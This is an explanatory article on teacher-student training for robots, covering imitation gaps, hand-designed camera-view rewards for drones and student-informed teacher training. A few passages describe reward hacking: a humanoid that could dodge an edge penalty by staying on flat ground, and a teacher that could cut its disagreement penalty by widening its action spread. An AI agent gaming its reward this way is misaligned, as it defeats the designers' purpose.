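# Changing a teacher's reward so that a student can imitate it, and how this can break task learning or invite reward hacking

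## Why can a student fail to copy a teacher that does the task perfectly?

Teacher–student training is a method for building agents, most often robots, that must act on poor observations such as camera images. First, a policy called the teacher learns the task by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, with access to facts that the finished robot will lack, such as exact distances, hidden positions, and the shape of the ground. Researchers call these facts privileged information. Then a second policy, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from the observations that the robot will have. Engineers deploy the student and leave the teacher in the simulator.

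A policy is a rule that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step, and the task reward, the one a designer starts from, measures only how well the task is going. The return is the total reward over one attempt. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Reinforcement learning is then a search for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

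$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

### Why anyone trains a privileged teacher

*RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to cross slopes, stairs and stepping stones. Its teachers, one for each kind of terrain, received a height map, a grid of exact ground heights that covered 1.6 metres by 1 metre with a value every 10 centimetres. The student had no height map and worked from depth cameras, which record distance instead of colour, and noisy readings of the robot's joints.

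Training on the cameras from the start would have been slow, because a simulator has to render an image for every camera at every step. With 1,024 simulated robots carrying two cameras each, one standard simulator took 70 seconds per iteration. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own renderer, which cut this to 1.5 seconds, but they still ran only 1,024 simulated robots per graphics card for the student, compared with 4,096 for the teachers.

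An agent that learns by trial and error also has to explore until it succeeds before it can learn from success. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, point out that this takes even more attempts when the agent's input is an image. A student with a teacher can skip most of this exploration because it gets a correct action to copy at every step. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, cite controlled experiments in which copying a teacher converged faster and more stably than reinforcement learning without the privileged information. They think this is probably because it separates learning to see from learning to act.

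The student often copies the teacher very well. With cameras at front and back, the humanoid student reached the same difficulty level as its teachers on all four terrains when walking forwards and backwards. When it had to walk in every direction, it reached only level 4.5 on the stepping stones, compared with the teacher's 5.6. This teacher-student pipeline is still standard for legged robots. *ViSiR-Parkour* (Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues, 2026) used it for a four-legged robot that jumps gaps and climbs rocks, though the student learned from the task reward as well as from the teacher's actions.

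### What copying averages away

The simplest way to copy a teacher is behaviour cloning. While the teacher acts, a computer records what the student would have observed at each moment and the action the teacher took. The student then learns by supervised training to predict the action from the observation.

Behaviour cloning can fail even when teacher and student observe exactly the same things. The student makes a small mistake, reaches a state the teacher never visited, and makes a larger mistake because it has no example to follow there. DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this problem by having the teacher label each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The student then trains again with these labels added to its data. After some rounds, the data cover the states that the student's mistakes lead to.

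A student can also fail because it lacks information that the teacher has, and more labels do not solve this problem. Messikommer and colleagues built a small maze in which the teacher can tell lava from safe path and the student cannot. The teacher takes a shortcut between the lava cells. Neither behaviour cloning nor DAgger produced a student that could take this shortcut, because safe cells and lava cells look identical to the student. This is an example of aliasing, where two situations look the same to the student but the teacher acts differently in them.

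What the student learns under aliasing follows from a short calculation. Suppose it receives an observation $o$ that several situations $s$ could have produced, and let $w(s)$ be the share of the training examples with that observation that come from situation $s$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is large when the student gives a low probability to the teacher's action. For this one observation the loss is

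$$-\sum_s w(s)\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\log \pi_S(a\mid o)\;=\;-\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\log \pi_S(a\mid o),\qquad \bar\pi(a)=\sum_s w(s)\,\pi_T(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. The teacher enters the right-hand side only through its average $\bar\pi$, and the expression is smallest when the student's probabilities equal that average. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this in general and call it policy averaging. A bigger network or a longer dataset only brings the student closer to the same average.

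The humanoid student has continuous actions and was trained on squared error, so its best fit to conflicting labels is their mean, which may be an action the teacher would never take. For example, if the teacher steps to the left of a hole in some cases and to the right in others, the mean can be a step into the hole.

How much reward the student loses by averaging the teacher's actions depends on the reward for each action, which the imitation loss doesn't include. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example with two doors. The correct door is left or right with equal probability, and only the teacher knows which. The reward is 2 for opening the left door when it is correct, 1 for opening the right door when it is correct, and 0 for opening the wrong door. The teacher always picks correctly, so the student learns to open each door half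 the time and gets an average reward of 0.75. It would get an average of 1 by always opening the left door.

In another version, either door gives a reward of 1 if it is the correct one, and the agent can listen first, for a penalty of 0.1, to find out which one that is. A student that listened would get 0.9. The teacher already knows the answer and never listens, so the student never learns to listen and gets 0.5 on average by guessing. A teacher that has the information gives no examples of how to gather it, which Song and colleagues single out as the best-documented failure of the whole approach.

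Trying to copy the teacher can even leave the student worse off than not trying. Weihs and colleagues describe a task with four doors. One gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which an agent could learn over many attempts. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change each time. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student doesn't know, so it picks among the three at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. In their experiment, imitation methods scored −0.59 even after tuning.

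*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a teacher "impossibly good" when information the student lacks earns it a return that no policy without that information could reach. The difference in performance between the teacher and the student that copied it is called the imitation gap.

### The lighthouse, by hand

Weihs and colleagues give an example small enough to solve completely. A corridor has cells numbered from −N to N, and the agent starts at 0 and steps left or right. The goal is at either end with equal probability, and the teacher knows which. Suppose that N = 10 and the student sees only the cell it stands on.

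The teacher needs 10 steps. A student's best strategy is to choose an end, walk there, and turn back if the goal is missing. Half the time that takes 10 steps and half the time 30, so the average is 2N = 20.

Now the imitator. As long as it has not reached an end, nothing it has observed says where the goal is. The teacher's label is "left" in half of these cases and "right" in the other half, so the student learns to toss a coin at every step. A random walk from the middle takes N² steps on average to reach one end or the other, here 100. If the goal is there, the episode is over. If not, a student with a memory now knows as much as the teacher and walks the 2N cells back without hesitation:

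$$N^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2N \;=\; N^2+N \;=\; 110.$$

A student without memory steps away from the empty end, forgets that it was there, and goes back to tossing coins. A random walk from one end of the corridor to the other takes (2N)² = 400 steps on average, so the total becomes

$$N^2+\tfrac12\,(2N)^2 \;=\; 3N^2 \;=\; 300.$$

A student with memory that imitates the teacher needs 110 steps, while a searcher with memory needs 20. The student that needs 300 steps has no memory, so comparing it with that searcher would be unfair. Without memory, tossing a fair coin is about the best rule, because favouring one end makes the other much harder to reach.

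The numbers also depend on the assumptions that the student fits its labels perfectly and that every step counts equally, whenever it comes. A student that sees one cell to each side does slightly better, with 91 steps for the imitator with memory and 19 for the best searcher. The most important assumption is that the training data is spread evenly over every possible history of steps, as Weihs and colleagues have it. If a student with memory clones only the teacher's own walks, it learns to keep going in the direction of its first step, because the teacher always does. It therefore picks a direction at random, walks to that end, and half the time finds the end empty, a situation missing from its training data. DAgger supplies the missing label, but it also labels the student's own walks through the middle of the corridor. There "left" and "right" come up equally often, so the student wanders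 back and forth instead of walking straight to one end.

In *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same problem with a coin hidden in one of three boxes. They split the student's error into error from the limits of its network and error from aliasing, and argue that every round of DAgger adds conflicting labels and so increases the aliasing error. It seems clear that DAgger cannot remove the aliasing error, but whether the student's score drops as that error grows varies from task to task.

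### How much of the failure is missing information?

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) provide the most direct test in *RAIL*. Their method, representation-aligned imitation learning (RAIL), limits what the teacher can use. For comparison, they trained ordinary teachers on four simulated tasks and copied them by behaviour cloning and by DAgger. The teachers had a 100% success rate on the three tasks that measure success rate.

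| Task | What only the teacher observes | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | which of four corners is the target | 24% | 38% |
| TunnelVision | obstacles beside and behind the agent | 12% | 15% |
| CollectHealth | positions of boxes outside the camera's view | 28% | 84% |

The 24% in Corners is roughly what a student would score by going to a random corner, much like the cloned student in the corridor. DAgger adds little in Corners and TunnelVision. In CollectHealth it recovers most of the loss, which suggests that drift was the larger problem there. In the fourth task, where the student sees only half of a running robot, DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning, scoring −484 against −268. The teacher's return was 2,187.

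Plain reinforcement learning from the student's observations solved Corners and TunnelVision every time, so neither task is too hard for the student. When Mammadov and colleagues repeated the copying with the missing information restored, both methods scored 100% on the three tasks in the table and more than 2,090 on the running robot. In CollectHealth, this control changes two things at once, because it replaced the student's camera images with a short list of coordinates, which are easier to learn from as well as more informative. The running robot is a cleaner test because the student kept its images and regained only the hidden half, and nearly all of the gap went away.

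### When the gap is zero

Mammadov and colleagues also write down a condition under which a student can copy its teacher exactly:

$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$$

For the student to copy the teacher, the teacher's action $a^T$ must not depend on anything else in the teacher's observation $o^T$ once the student's observation $o^S$ is given. The teacher can still receive privileged information, as long as its behaviour does not change with it. According to a proposition in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024), copying may fail when the teacher's actions differ a lot across states that the student cannot tell apart.

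The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A teacher that chose between two equally good doors by a coin flip the student can't see would violate it, yet the student would do just as well by choosing at random. A teacher can also meet the condition and still be bad at the task, as one that always stands still would be.

In the corridor, a teacher could meet the condition by searching without using its extra information. It would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there. The teacher would then take 20 steps on average instead of 10, but a student with memory could copy it exactly and take 20 instead of 110. Behaviour is called imitable if a policy with only the student's observations can reproduce it. The corridor shows why a designer might accept a somewhat worse teacher to make its behaviour imitable.

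The teacher knows the answer, so it earns more task reward by walking straight to it than by searching. Some designers accept this and correct the student afterwards, usually with further reinforcement learning. Others change the teacher's reward. Adding terms to a reward to steer or speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it is routine in robotics. Zhang and colleagues, for example, subtract reward when the humanoid's foot lands on the edge of a stepping stone. Reward shaping can lead to reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For instance, the humanoid could avoid the edge penalty by never leaving flat ground.

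Researchers disagree about whether this danger is serious for teachers, and the warning against changing their reward comes from one sentence. In May 2026, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) presented an earlier version of RAIL in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*. They recommended the method because it leaves the teacher's reward structure alone, and wrote that changing that structure "can break task learning or lead to reward hacking by the agent". They cite no source for the warning and report no experiment designed to test it. Judging by their introduction, they had in mind a hand-written reward for drone flight and the student-informed teacher training of Messikommer and colleagues. Their November paper on RAIL still objects to changing the reward, because the balance between task and imitability is hard to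 set, but it no longer mentions reward hacking.

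## How do designers reward a teacher by hand for being easy to copy?

A designer who knows what the student will be unable to see can reward the teacher for bringing it into view. Most published examples involve quadrotors (drones with four rotors) that carry a fixed camera. The rotors usually all point the same way, so the drone has to tilt to accelerate, and the camera tilts with it. The fastest route may therefore leave the camera pointing away from the next obstacle, which hinders the student but not the teacher. On one simulated obstacle course, Messikommer and colleagues' teachers succeeded in over 98% of flights, while students trained on them by behaviour cloning or DAgger succeeded in fewer than 10%.

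### Facing the direction of flight

The best-documented remedy comes from Song, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Perception-Aware Agile Flight in Cluttered Environments*. Their drone had to reach a goal as fast as possible without hitting anything. The teacher received the drone's full state and directions from a collision-free path computed in advance. The student received depth images, its own velocity and its orientation. At each step the teacher's reward was

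$$r = 5.0\,r_{p}+0.01\,s+5.5\,r_{wp}-0.5\,r_{obs}-0.02\,\lVert\omega\rVert+0.05\,r_{pa}$$

Here $r_p$ is progress along the planned path, $s$ is the distance reached, $r_{wp}$ marks the passing of a waypoint, $r_{obs}$ marks a collision, and $\lVert\omega\rVert$ is how fast the drone is rotating. The last term, $r_{pa}$, is there for the student's sake:

$$r_{pa}=\exp\left(-\lVert\theta_{yaw}-\theta_{dir}\rVert\right)$$

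The angle $\theta_{yaw}$ is the camera's horizontal heading. The angle $\theta_{dir}$ is the direction from the drone to the farthest point on the planned path that it could reach in a straight line without a collision. With angles in radians, $r_{pa}$ is 1 when the two are equal and 0.21 when they differ by 90 degrees. Correcting a 90-degree difference therefore adds about 0.04 to the reward at each step.

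The weight of 0.05 applied in the sparser environments. For the hardest one, a cluttered race track with several waypoints, Song and colleagues doubled it to 0.1 and left every other weight alone. They also trained a teacher and student for this track without the view term:

| Policy | Success | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher without the view term | 100% | 7.78 s |
| Its student | 70% | 7.66 s |
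| Teacher with the view term | 100% | 8.52 s |
| Its student | 100% | 8.34 s |

The view term made the teacher almost 10% slower and its student much more reliable. That student failed none of its 20 flights, while the student of the teacher trained without the term failed six of 20. A difference this large would happen by chance in about one of 50 such comparisons, though that calculation covers only variation between flights, not between training runs.

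Facing forward slowed the teachers less on the easier courses. They were slower in nine of the twelve cases, by about 3% on average over all twelve. Song and colleagues write that facing forward did not require sacrificing flight time on these courses, which is true of the students. The students made up the time by cutting corners, a side effect of small copying errors, and the generous safety margin around obstacles in training left them room to do so. There is no student without the view term for these courses, so it's unclear whether the students needed it.

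The reward term is meant to give the student more information, but the teacher decides where to look by using the planned path, which the student never receives. The student has to work out when to turn from its depth images. The student trained and flew in the same fixed environments, which probably made this much easier, and Song and colleagues list poor generalisation to other environments as a limitation.

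### Pointing the camera at the next gate

Drone racing offers a more definite target, the next gate on the track. Xing, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning for Enhancing Robust Scene Transfer in Vision-based Agile Flight*, and Xing, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Imitation for Vision-Based Agile Flight*, both reward the teacher for aiming the camera at the gate's centre. *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* (2024) gives actual weights for the same kind of term, though its policy learns from processed camera images and has no teacher:

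$$r_{perc}=0.025\,\exp\left(-\delta^{4}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the camera's axis and the line to the gate's centre. Progress is worth 0.5 per metre gained on the gate, so a perfectly aimed camera earns as much per step as 5 centimetres of progress.

The fourth power makes the reward nearly flat around the centre and steep further out. With the camera 30 degrees off target, the drone gets 93% of the maximum, compared with 59% under Song and colleagues' formula. At 90 degrees it gets 0.2%, compared with 21%. This suits racing, where the gate has to be in the picture but doesn't have to be centred.

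Rewarding the teacher for facing the gates does not ensure that they are visible. Xing and colleagues (2024) used such a reward, but on the SplitS track the camera frames often contained no gate corners. Students trained on images with DAgger had a success rate of 57% on this track and 63% and 64% on the other two. Behaviour cloning failed completely on all three. Even with the view reward, imitation left much to correct. Further training by reinforcement learning raised the students' success rates to 76% on SplitS and 85% and 82% on the other tracks.

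Drones that learn by trial and error from their own cameras can do without the term. *Dream to Fly* (2025) and *SkyDreamer* (2025) both describe racing drones that learned to face the gates with no explicit reward for doing so. When the *Dream to Fly* researchers added extra gates to the scene, the drone divided its view between the real gates and the extra ones. These drones had to see the gates to earn their task reward. A teacher that already knows where the gates are has no such reason to look, which is why designers add one. (A learned penalty for disagreeing with the student can also produce camera-facing flight, as Messikommer and colleagues found with student-informed teacher training.)

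All the view terms so far reward the teacher at every step for being aligned, so it can collect more by flying for longer. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) rewards the change in angle instead. Its teacher gains 0.125 for each radian by which it reduces its orientation error and loses the same amount for each radian by which the error grows, so the total over a flight depends only on the first and last angles. The target is a view just beyond the goal, so the term may help the teacher complete the task as much as it helps the student imitate it.

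### Event cameras and humanoids

An event camera reports changes in brightness pixel by pixel instead of taking whole frames, which keeps its output sharp at high speed. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments*, gave the teacher of an event-camera drone rewards for following a commanded velocity and penalties for crashing, along with four auxiliary terms:

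- the cosine of the angle between the drone's heading and the commanded direction, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when they are opposite;
- a penalty for being close to obstacles, larger for those straight ahead;
- a penalty for changing the action from one step to the next;
- a penalty for commanding fast rotation.

The heading term avoids the oddity in Song and colleagues' version, because the student also receives the commanded direction and can tell where the teacher would look. The obstacle term is a penalty of $\exp(-d-(\phi-\beta)^2)$, averaged over obstacles, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $\beta$ is its angle and $\phi$ is the drone's heading. At a distance of 1 metre, the penalty is 0.37 if the obstacle is straight ahead and 0.12 if it is 60 degrees to the side. The teacher can therefore reduce the penalty by turning the camera away from the obstacle, which is the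 opposite of what the student needs. The heading term works against this, but the paper omits the weights, so it's hard to say which term has the stronger effect.

In simulation the student matched its teacher, with 100% success in sparser forests and 90% in denser ones. This can't all be credited to the view terms, because the teacher could perceive obstacles only within about 120 degrees in front of it, which limited its advantage over the student whatever the reward. Messikommer and colleagues also did not test a teacher without the view terms.

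*SUGARv2* (Wu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a humanoid robot that picks up and carries objects. The teacher's reward has three parts. The first rewards following a reference motion, and the second rewards matching the intended contact between hands and object. The third mainly discourages jerky or physically undesirable behaviour, but it also rewards the teacher for keeping the relevant objects and goals in the camera's view. Wu and colleagues added this camera-view reward to help the student.

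The teachers succeeded in 98% of simulated attempts. Students that only copied them averaged 41.4% over five tasks, and 3.6% at carrying a box. Adding reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward raised the average to 91%. Wu and colleagues didn't remove the reward for keeping things in view to measure its effect, but copying a teacher trained with it was clearly not enough for these tasks.

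### What each term takes for granted

Each of these terms reflects the designer's guess about what the student needs, and that guess would be wrong in some situations.

| Rewarded behaviour | Assumption | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Camera faces the flight direction (Song and colleagues) | The obstacles that matter are ahead and visible | One obstacle hides another |
| Camera points at the next gate (Xing and colleagues) | Aiming at the gate puts it in the picture | A manoeuvre forces the camera away |
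| Heading matches the command (Messikommer and colleagues) | The drone flies roughly where it is told | It swerves sideways around a tree |
| Slow rotation (Xing and colleagues) | Motion blur is what hides the information | The image is sharp but shows the wrong thing |
| Small changes in action (Messikommer and colleagues) | Good flying is smooth | An obstacle appears late |
| Objects and goals stay in view (Wu and colleagues) | The student can locate whatever is in the frame | The robot's own hand covers the object |

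Messikommer and colleagues say the action and rotation penalties are for smooth control and stable flight, so any benefit to the student is a side effect. Xing and colleagues say in both of their papers that slower rotation also reduces blur.

A more basic problem is that looking at an object is different from searching for it. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), a simulated robot arm with a narrow-view camera on its wrist had to find and pick up a cube placed at random in a 10 by 20 centimetre area. The teacher knew where the cube was and never scanned for it. The student learned to move towards the middle of the area, whether or not the cube was there.

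That teacher had no view reward, but one probably wouldn't have helped much. A teacher that knew the cube's position would turn the camera straight towards it, so the student would still have no examples of searching, just as the student at the two doors had no examples of listening. View rewards work best when the student can already tell roughly where to look, for example because it knows which way it has been told to fly.

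### Prior knowledge and tuning

Mammadov and colleagues object that hand-written rewards need heavy feature engineering and rely on knowledge of the environment that is generally not available. In their November paper, they cite Song and colleagues and the event-camera work as examples of careful reward design.

How much this matters depends on the task. Whoever attaches a camera to a drone knows which way it points and can easily see that the drone should look where it is going. The tasks that Mammadov and colleagues used to test RAIL are different. In Corners, nothing in the student's observations marks the target corner before the student reaches it, so no view term could reveal it. With the running robot, half of the image is hidden, and the student can't uncover it by moving differently. For these tasks the objection is right, and if anything too mild, since more knowledge wouldn't help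 a designer write a view term.

In TunnelVision, by contrast, a designer could use one line of code to reward the teacher for facing a cell before stepping into it, since the student sees the three cells in front of it and the agent can turn on the spot. Mammadov and colleagues did not include a hand-written reward like this among their baselines, so they support their objection only by argument.

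Some evidence in the papers supports the complaint about tuning. Song and colleagues needed a different weight for their hardest track. Xing and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, settled their reward weights over repeated rounds of simulation and real flight. *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* says only that its weights were chosen empirically. None of these papers reports how much work went into the view term alone. Most of the weights are for progress, crashes and smooth control, which a designer has to balance anyway, and the view term adds only one or two more.

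However, the term takes almost no compute, because the simulator already has the angles and there is no need to render an image or train another network. Mistakes in it are also easy to spot. In the 2024 paper by Xing and colleagues, for example, the gate term appears as $\lambda_2\exp(\lambda_3\,\delta^4)$ with both coefficients described as positive, which would reward the drone for looking away from the gate. This is surely a misprint, and anyone who knows what the term is for can see it. A mistake inside a learned penalty would be much harder to find.

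Students of these teachers have also worked on real robots, though none of the papers reports a real-world trial of a student whose teacher lacked the view term. Song and colleagues flew a physical drone at up to 54 kilometres per hour, using simulated depth images and virtual obstacles so that a mistake would not destroy it. The event-camera drone avoided real obstacles in all five test environments and reached 9.8 metres per second. It used its own camera but got its position from an external tracking system. The humanoid, which used its own camera and was trained without real-world data, succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts. When it missed a grasp, it often continued the motion empty-handed.

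## How does a penalty for disagreeing with the student work?

In student-informed teacher training (SITT), which Messikommer and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, the teacher and the student train together, and a disagreement penalty reduces the teacher's reward wherever its actions differ from the student's. The penalty measures where the student has trouble imitating the teacher, so the designer doesn't have to guess what the student needs or specify where the camera should point. A student that cannot see an obstacle will copy the teacher badly near it, and the penalty there gives the teacher a reason to bring the obstacle into view or keep away from it.

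### The bound behind the penalty

SITT starts from a theorem that limits how much reward a student can lose by copying its teacher imperfectly. The theorem measures the disagreement between them in a state $s$ by the KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)=\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi_S(a\mid s)}$$

This is zero when the student gives every action the same probability as the teacher does, and it grows when the student gives a low probability to actions that the teacher favours. Let $\epsilon$ be the average disagreement over the states that the teacher visits, and let $r_{max}$ be the largest size that the reward can have at one step. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved the version that SITT uses:

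$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi_S)\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt2\,r_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

The left-hand side is the imitation gap, so the gap must shrink to zero as the disagreement does. At realistic values, though, the theorem guarantees nothing. With $r_{max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is 2.83 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 2,830. But with rewards between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no gap can exceed 200. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 is about the disagreement of a student that picks a deterministic teacher's action 99% of the time, which most engineers would call excellent copying. The bound drops below 200 only when $\epsilon$ is under 0.00005, which means the student can pick a wrong action only about once in 20,000.

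The large numbers come from two factors of 1/(1−γ), each 100 here, in the proof by Xu and colleagues. One arises because a student that acts differently also reaches different states, and the difference can last for the rest of the attempt. The other comes from converting a difference in behaviour into a difference in total reward. Neither factor is an artefact of the proof. In their worst-case example, a single choice at the start determines whether the reward is 1 or −1 at every later step. The teacher makes the good choice with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.85. With γ = 0.99, the gap in total reward is 9.9.

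For this example, the bound above gives about 295, which is roughly 30 times too large. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) has a similar bound that uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. That bound gives 10, which is almost exactly right. So nearly all of the slack in this case comes from the step in the proof that replaces total variation with KL divergence, the quantity SITT penalises. The theorem gives good reason to expect that less disagreement will help the student, but very little information about how much.

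### From the bound to a reward

Most imitation methods reduce the disagreement by improving the student. Messikommer and colleagues also change the teacher, which they train to maximise

$$\tilde J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_T}\big[\,r-D_{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)\,\big]$$

where the average is over the states that the teacher visits and the actions it takes there. This is not quite the theorem turned into a reward. A faithful version, written per step, would subtract the square root of the average disagreement multiplied by 2√2·r_max/(1−γ), which is 283 for the numbers above. The task reward would hardly count. SITT drops the square root and the constant, and in practice multiplies the disagreement by a penalty weight λ that the designer chooses.

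Training the teacher requires the gradient of this objective, the direction in which to change the teacher's network parameters θ. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be its probability when the teacher acts. Let $R(\tau)$ be its discounted task reward and $D_\theta(\tau)$ its discounted disagreement. The objective is then proportional to

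$$\int p_\theta(\tau)\,\big(R(\tau)-D_\theta(\tau)\big)\,d\tau$$

The parameters enter the disagreement in two places. They determine which trajectories occur, and they determine how far the teacher's actions are from the student's along each one. The product rule therefore gives

$$\nabla_\theta\tilde J\;\propto\;\underbrace{\int \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,\big(R(\tau)-D_\theta(\tau)\big)\,d\tau}_{\text{reward penalty}}\;-\;\underbrace{\int p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta D_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau}_{\text{direct pull}}$$

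Any policy-gradient algorithm computes the integral marked "reward penalty" when the reward at each step is the task reward minus the disagreement. This term makes trajectories with little disagreement more likely. The direct pull moves the teacher's action probabilities towards the student's in the states the teacher already visits, but doesn't steer the teacher towards states where the two disagree less.

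The disagreement at a given step depends on the state and not on which action the teacher draws there, so the reward penalty can favour one action over another only through the states that follow. In the lava maze, for example, teacher and student may agree perfectly about stepping through the entrance and disagree only further in. The direct pull then has nothing to correct at the entrance, but the reward penalty adds up the later disagreement and makes entering less attractive.

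The same two parts appear in language model training, where a KL penalty often keeps a model close to a reference version of itself. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that some software penalises each word separately and so computes only part of the gradient. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the missing part penalises an early word for the divergence it causes later. Their reference model stays fixed, whereas the student in SITT keeps learning, so the gradient above is correct only for the current student.

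The corridor from Weihs and colleagues shows how the penalty weight λ affects the teacher's choice and why it matters that the student keeps learning. Suppose that each step reduces the teacher's reward by 1, and ignore discounting. The straight walk takes 10 steps, and a student that tosses a coin disagrees with each one by log 2, or 0.69, so the walk reduces the teacher's total reward by 10 + 6.9λ. Searching reduces it by 20 on average, with no disagreement penalty once a student with memory has learned to copy the search. Searching is then better for the teacher if λ exceeds about 1.44.

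Reaching that behaviour through training is harder. Suppose the straight-walking teacher tries always going left first. The student still tosses coins, so the first 10 steps incur the same penalty as before, and the search adds 10 steps on average. The walk back from an empty end adds no penalty because the student already agrees with the teacher there. No value of λ makes this change increase the teacher's reward immediately, because the penalty drops only after the student has learned the new behaviour. Random variation during training may get the pair past this point, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

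For robots with continuous actions, the teacher draws each action from a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on its preferred action. In SITT, the student's bell curve has the same spread σ. With one action dimension, the disagreement is then

$$D_{KL}=\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_S)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ are the preferred actions. If these differ by 0.2, the disagreement is 0.5 when σ is 0.2 and 2 when σ is 0.1, so a confident teacher pays more for the same difference. Messikommer and colleagues write that the gradient also widens the spread, which encourages exploration. This is hard to square with their description of the networks, in which only the ordinary reinforcement learning update changes the spread. A wider spread would also lower the penalty without making the teacher easier to copy, which is one possible loophole.

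### Predicting the student without rendering images

Computing the penalty requires the student's action at every step the teacher takes. But the student acts on images, and rendering one at every step would require the computation that a privileged teacher is supposed to avoid. SITT therefore trains a third network, the proxy student, which receives the teacher's observations and predicts what the student would do. In the lava maze, the proxy's observations distinguish lava from path, but it has to learn to ignore the difference because the student behaves the same way in front of both.

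Only some of the simulated robots then need a camera. In the drawer-opening task, 128 of 4,096 had one, so training used about 3.1 million images for 98 million steps of experience. The saving was much smaller for the drone, where 64 of 100 simulated environments rendered images. The penalty is only as accurate as the proxy, and Messikommer and colleagues do not report how closely the proxy's predictions matched the real student.

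The teacher, student and proxy also share the last part of their networks, called the action decoder. Each has its own encoder, which turns its observations into a list of numbers called features, and the shared decoder turns those features into an action. In the two robot tasks, the decoder is a single layer, and the student's encoder is built on DINOv2, an existing image network with frozen weights. The decoder learns only from the teacher's reinforcement learning, which draws on far more experience than the set of rendered images. Because the student reuses this decoder, it only has to learn to produce, from an image, the features that the teacher produces from exact positions.

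Training repeats three phases:

1. **Roll-out.** The teacher acts in the simulator. At each step the algorithm subtracts $\lambda_1 D_{KL}(\pi_T\|\hat\pi_S)$ from the task reward, where $\hat\pi_S$ is the proxy student. It also renders the student's observations for a subset of the states.
2. **Policy update.** The teacher learns from the reduced reward by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update. The loss includes an extra term, $\lambda_2 D_{KL}(\pi_T\|\hat\pi_S)$, which supplies the direct pull.
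3. **Alignment.** On the states with rendered observations, the student's features move towards the teacher's, and the proxy's features move towards the student's. The teacher and the decoder stay fixed. If the teacher could move here too, all the networks could agree trivially by producing the same output everywhere.

The proxy that sets the penalty in one round therefore predicts the student from the end of the round before.

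In the derivation, the reward penalty and the direct pull come from the same term and have the same weight, so Mammadov and colleagues, who tested SITT in their May paper, write its objective with a single weight. The algorithm has two weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which the designer sets separately. In the maze, $\lambda_1$ was 1.9 and $\lambda_2$ was 0.001, while for the drawer they were 0.05 and 0.01. The two weights are not directly comparable, because PPO software usually rescales the reward signal but not the direct pull. Still, the teacher follows a mixture of the two parts that the designer found to work, rather than the exact gradient of the stated objective.

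### Going round the maze

The maze, the simplest test, is a block of 15 by 15 cells in the middle of a 21 by 21 grid, with an empty border three cells wide around it. A random path leads through the lava. The agent gets 10 for reaching the goal and 0.5 for each new path cell, and loses 0.5 for going back over a path cell. Stepping into lava loses it 0.1 and ends the attempt.

The teacher trained with the penalty walked round the maze, and its student copied this and reached the goal in every test run. Students trained by behaviour cloning and DAgger failed. So did a student that shared the teacher's action decoder but had no influence on the teacher. Messikommer and colleagues tested each method on 15 mazes over five training runs.

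The reward weights explain the change of route. The teacher gains 0.5 for each new path cell and loses 1.9 for each unit of disagreement, so a step along the path reduces its total reward if the disagreement exceeds 0.26. If the teacher is certain of its move, this happens whenever the student gives that move a probability below about 77%. A student that can't tell lava from path will usually give it a lower probability than that. But the teacher also gives up a lot of reward by going round, since a path right across the maze has at least 15 cells, worth 7.5 in total, compared with 10 for the goal.

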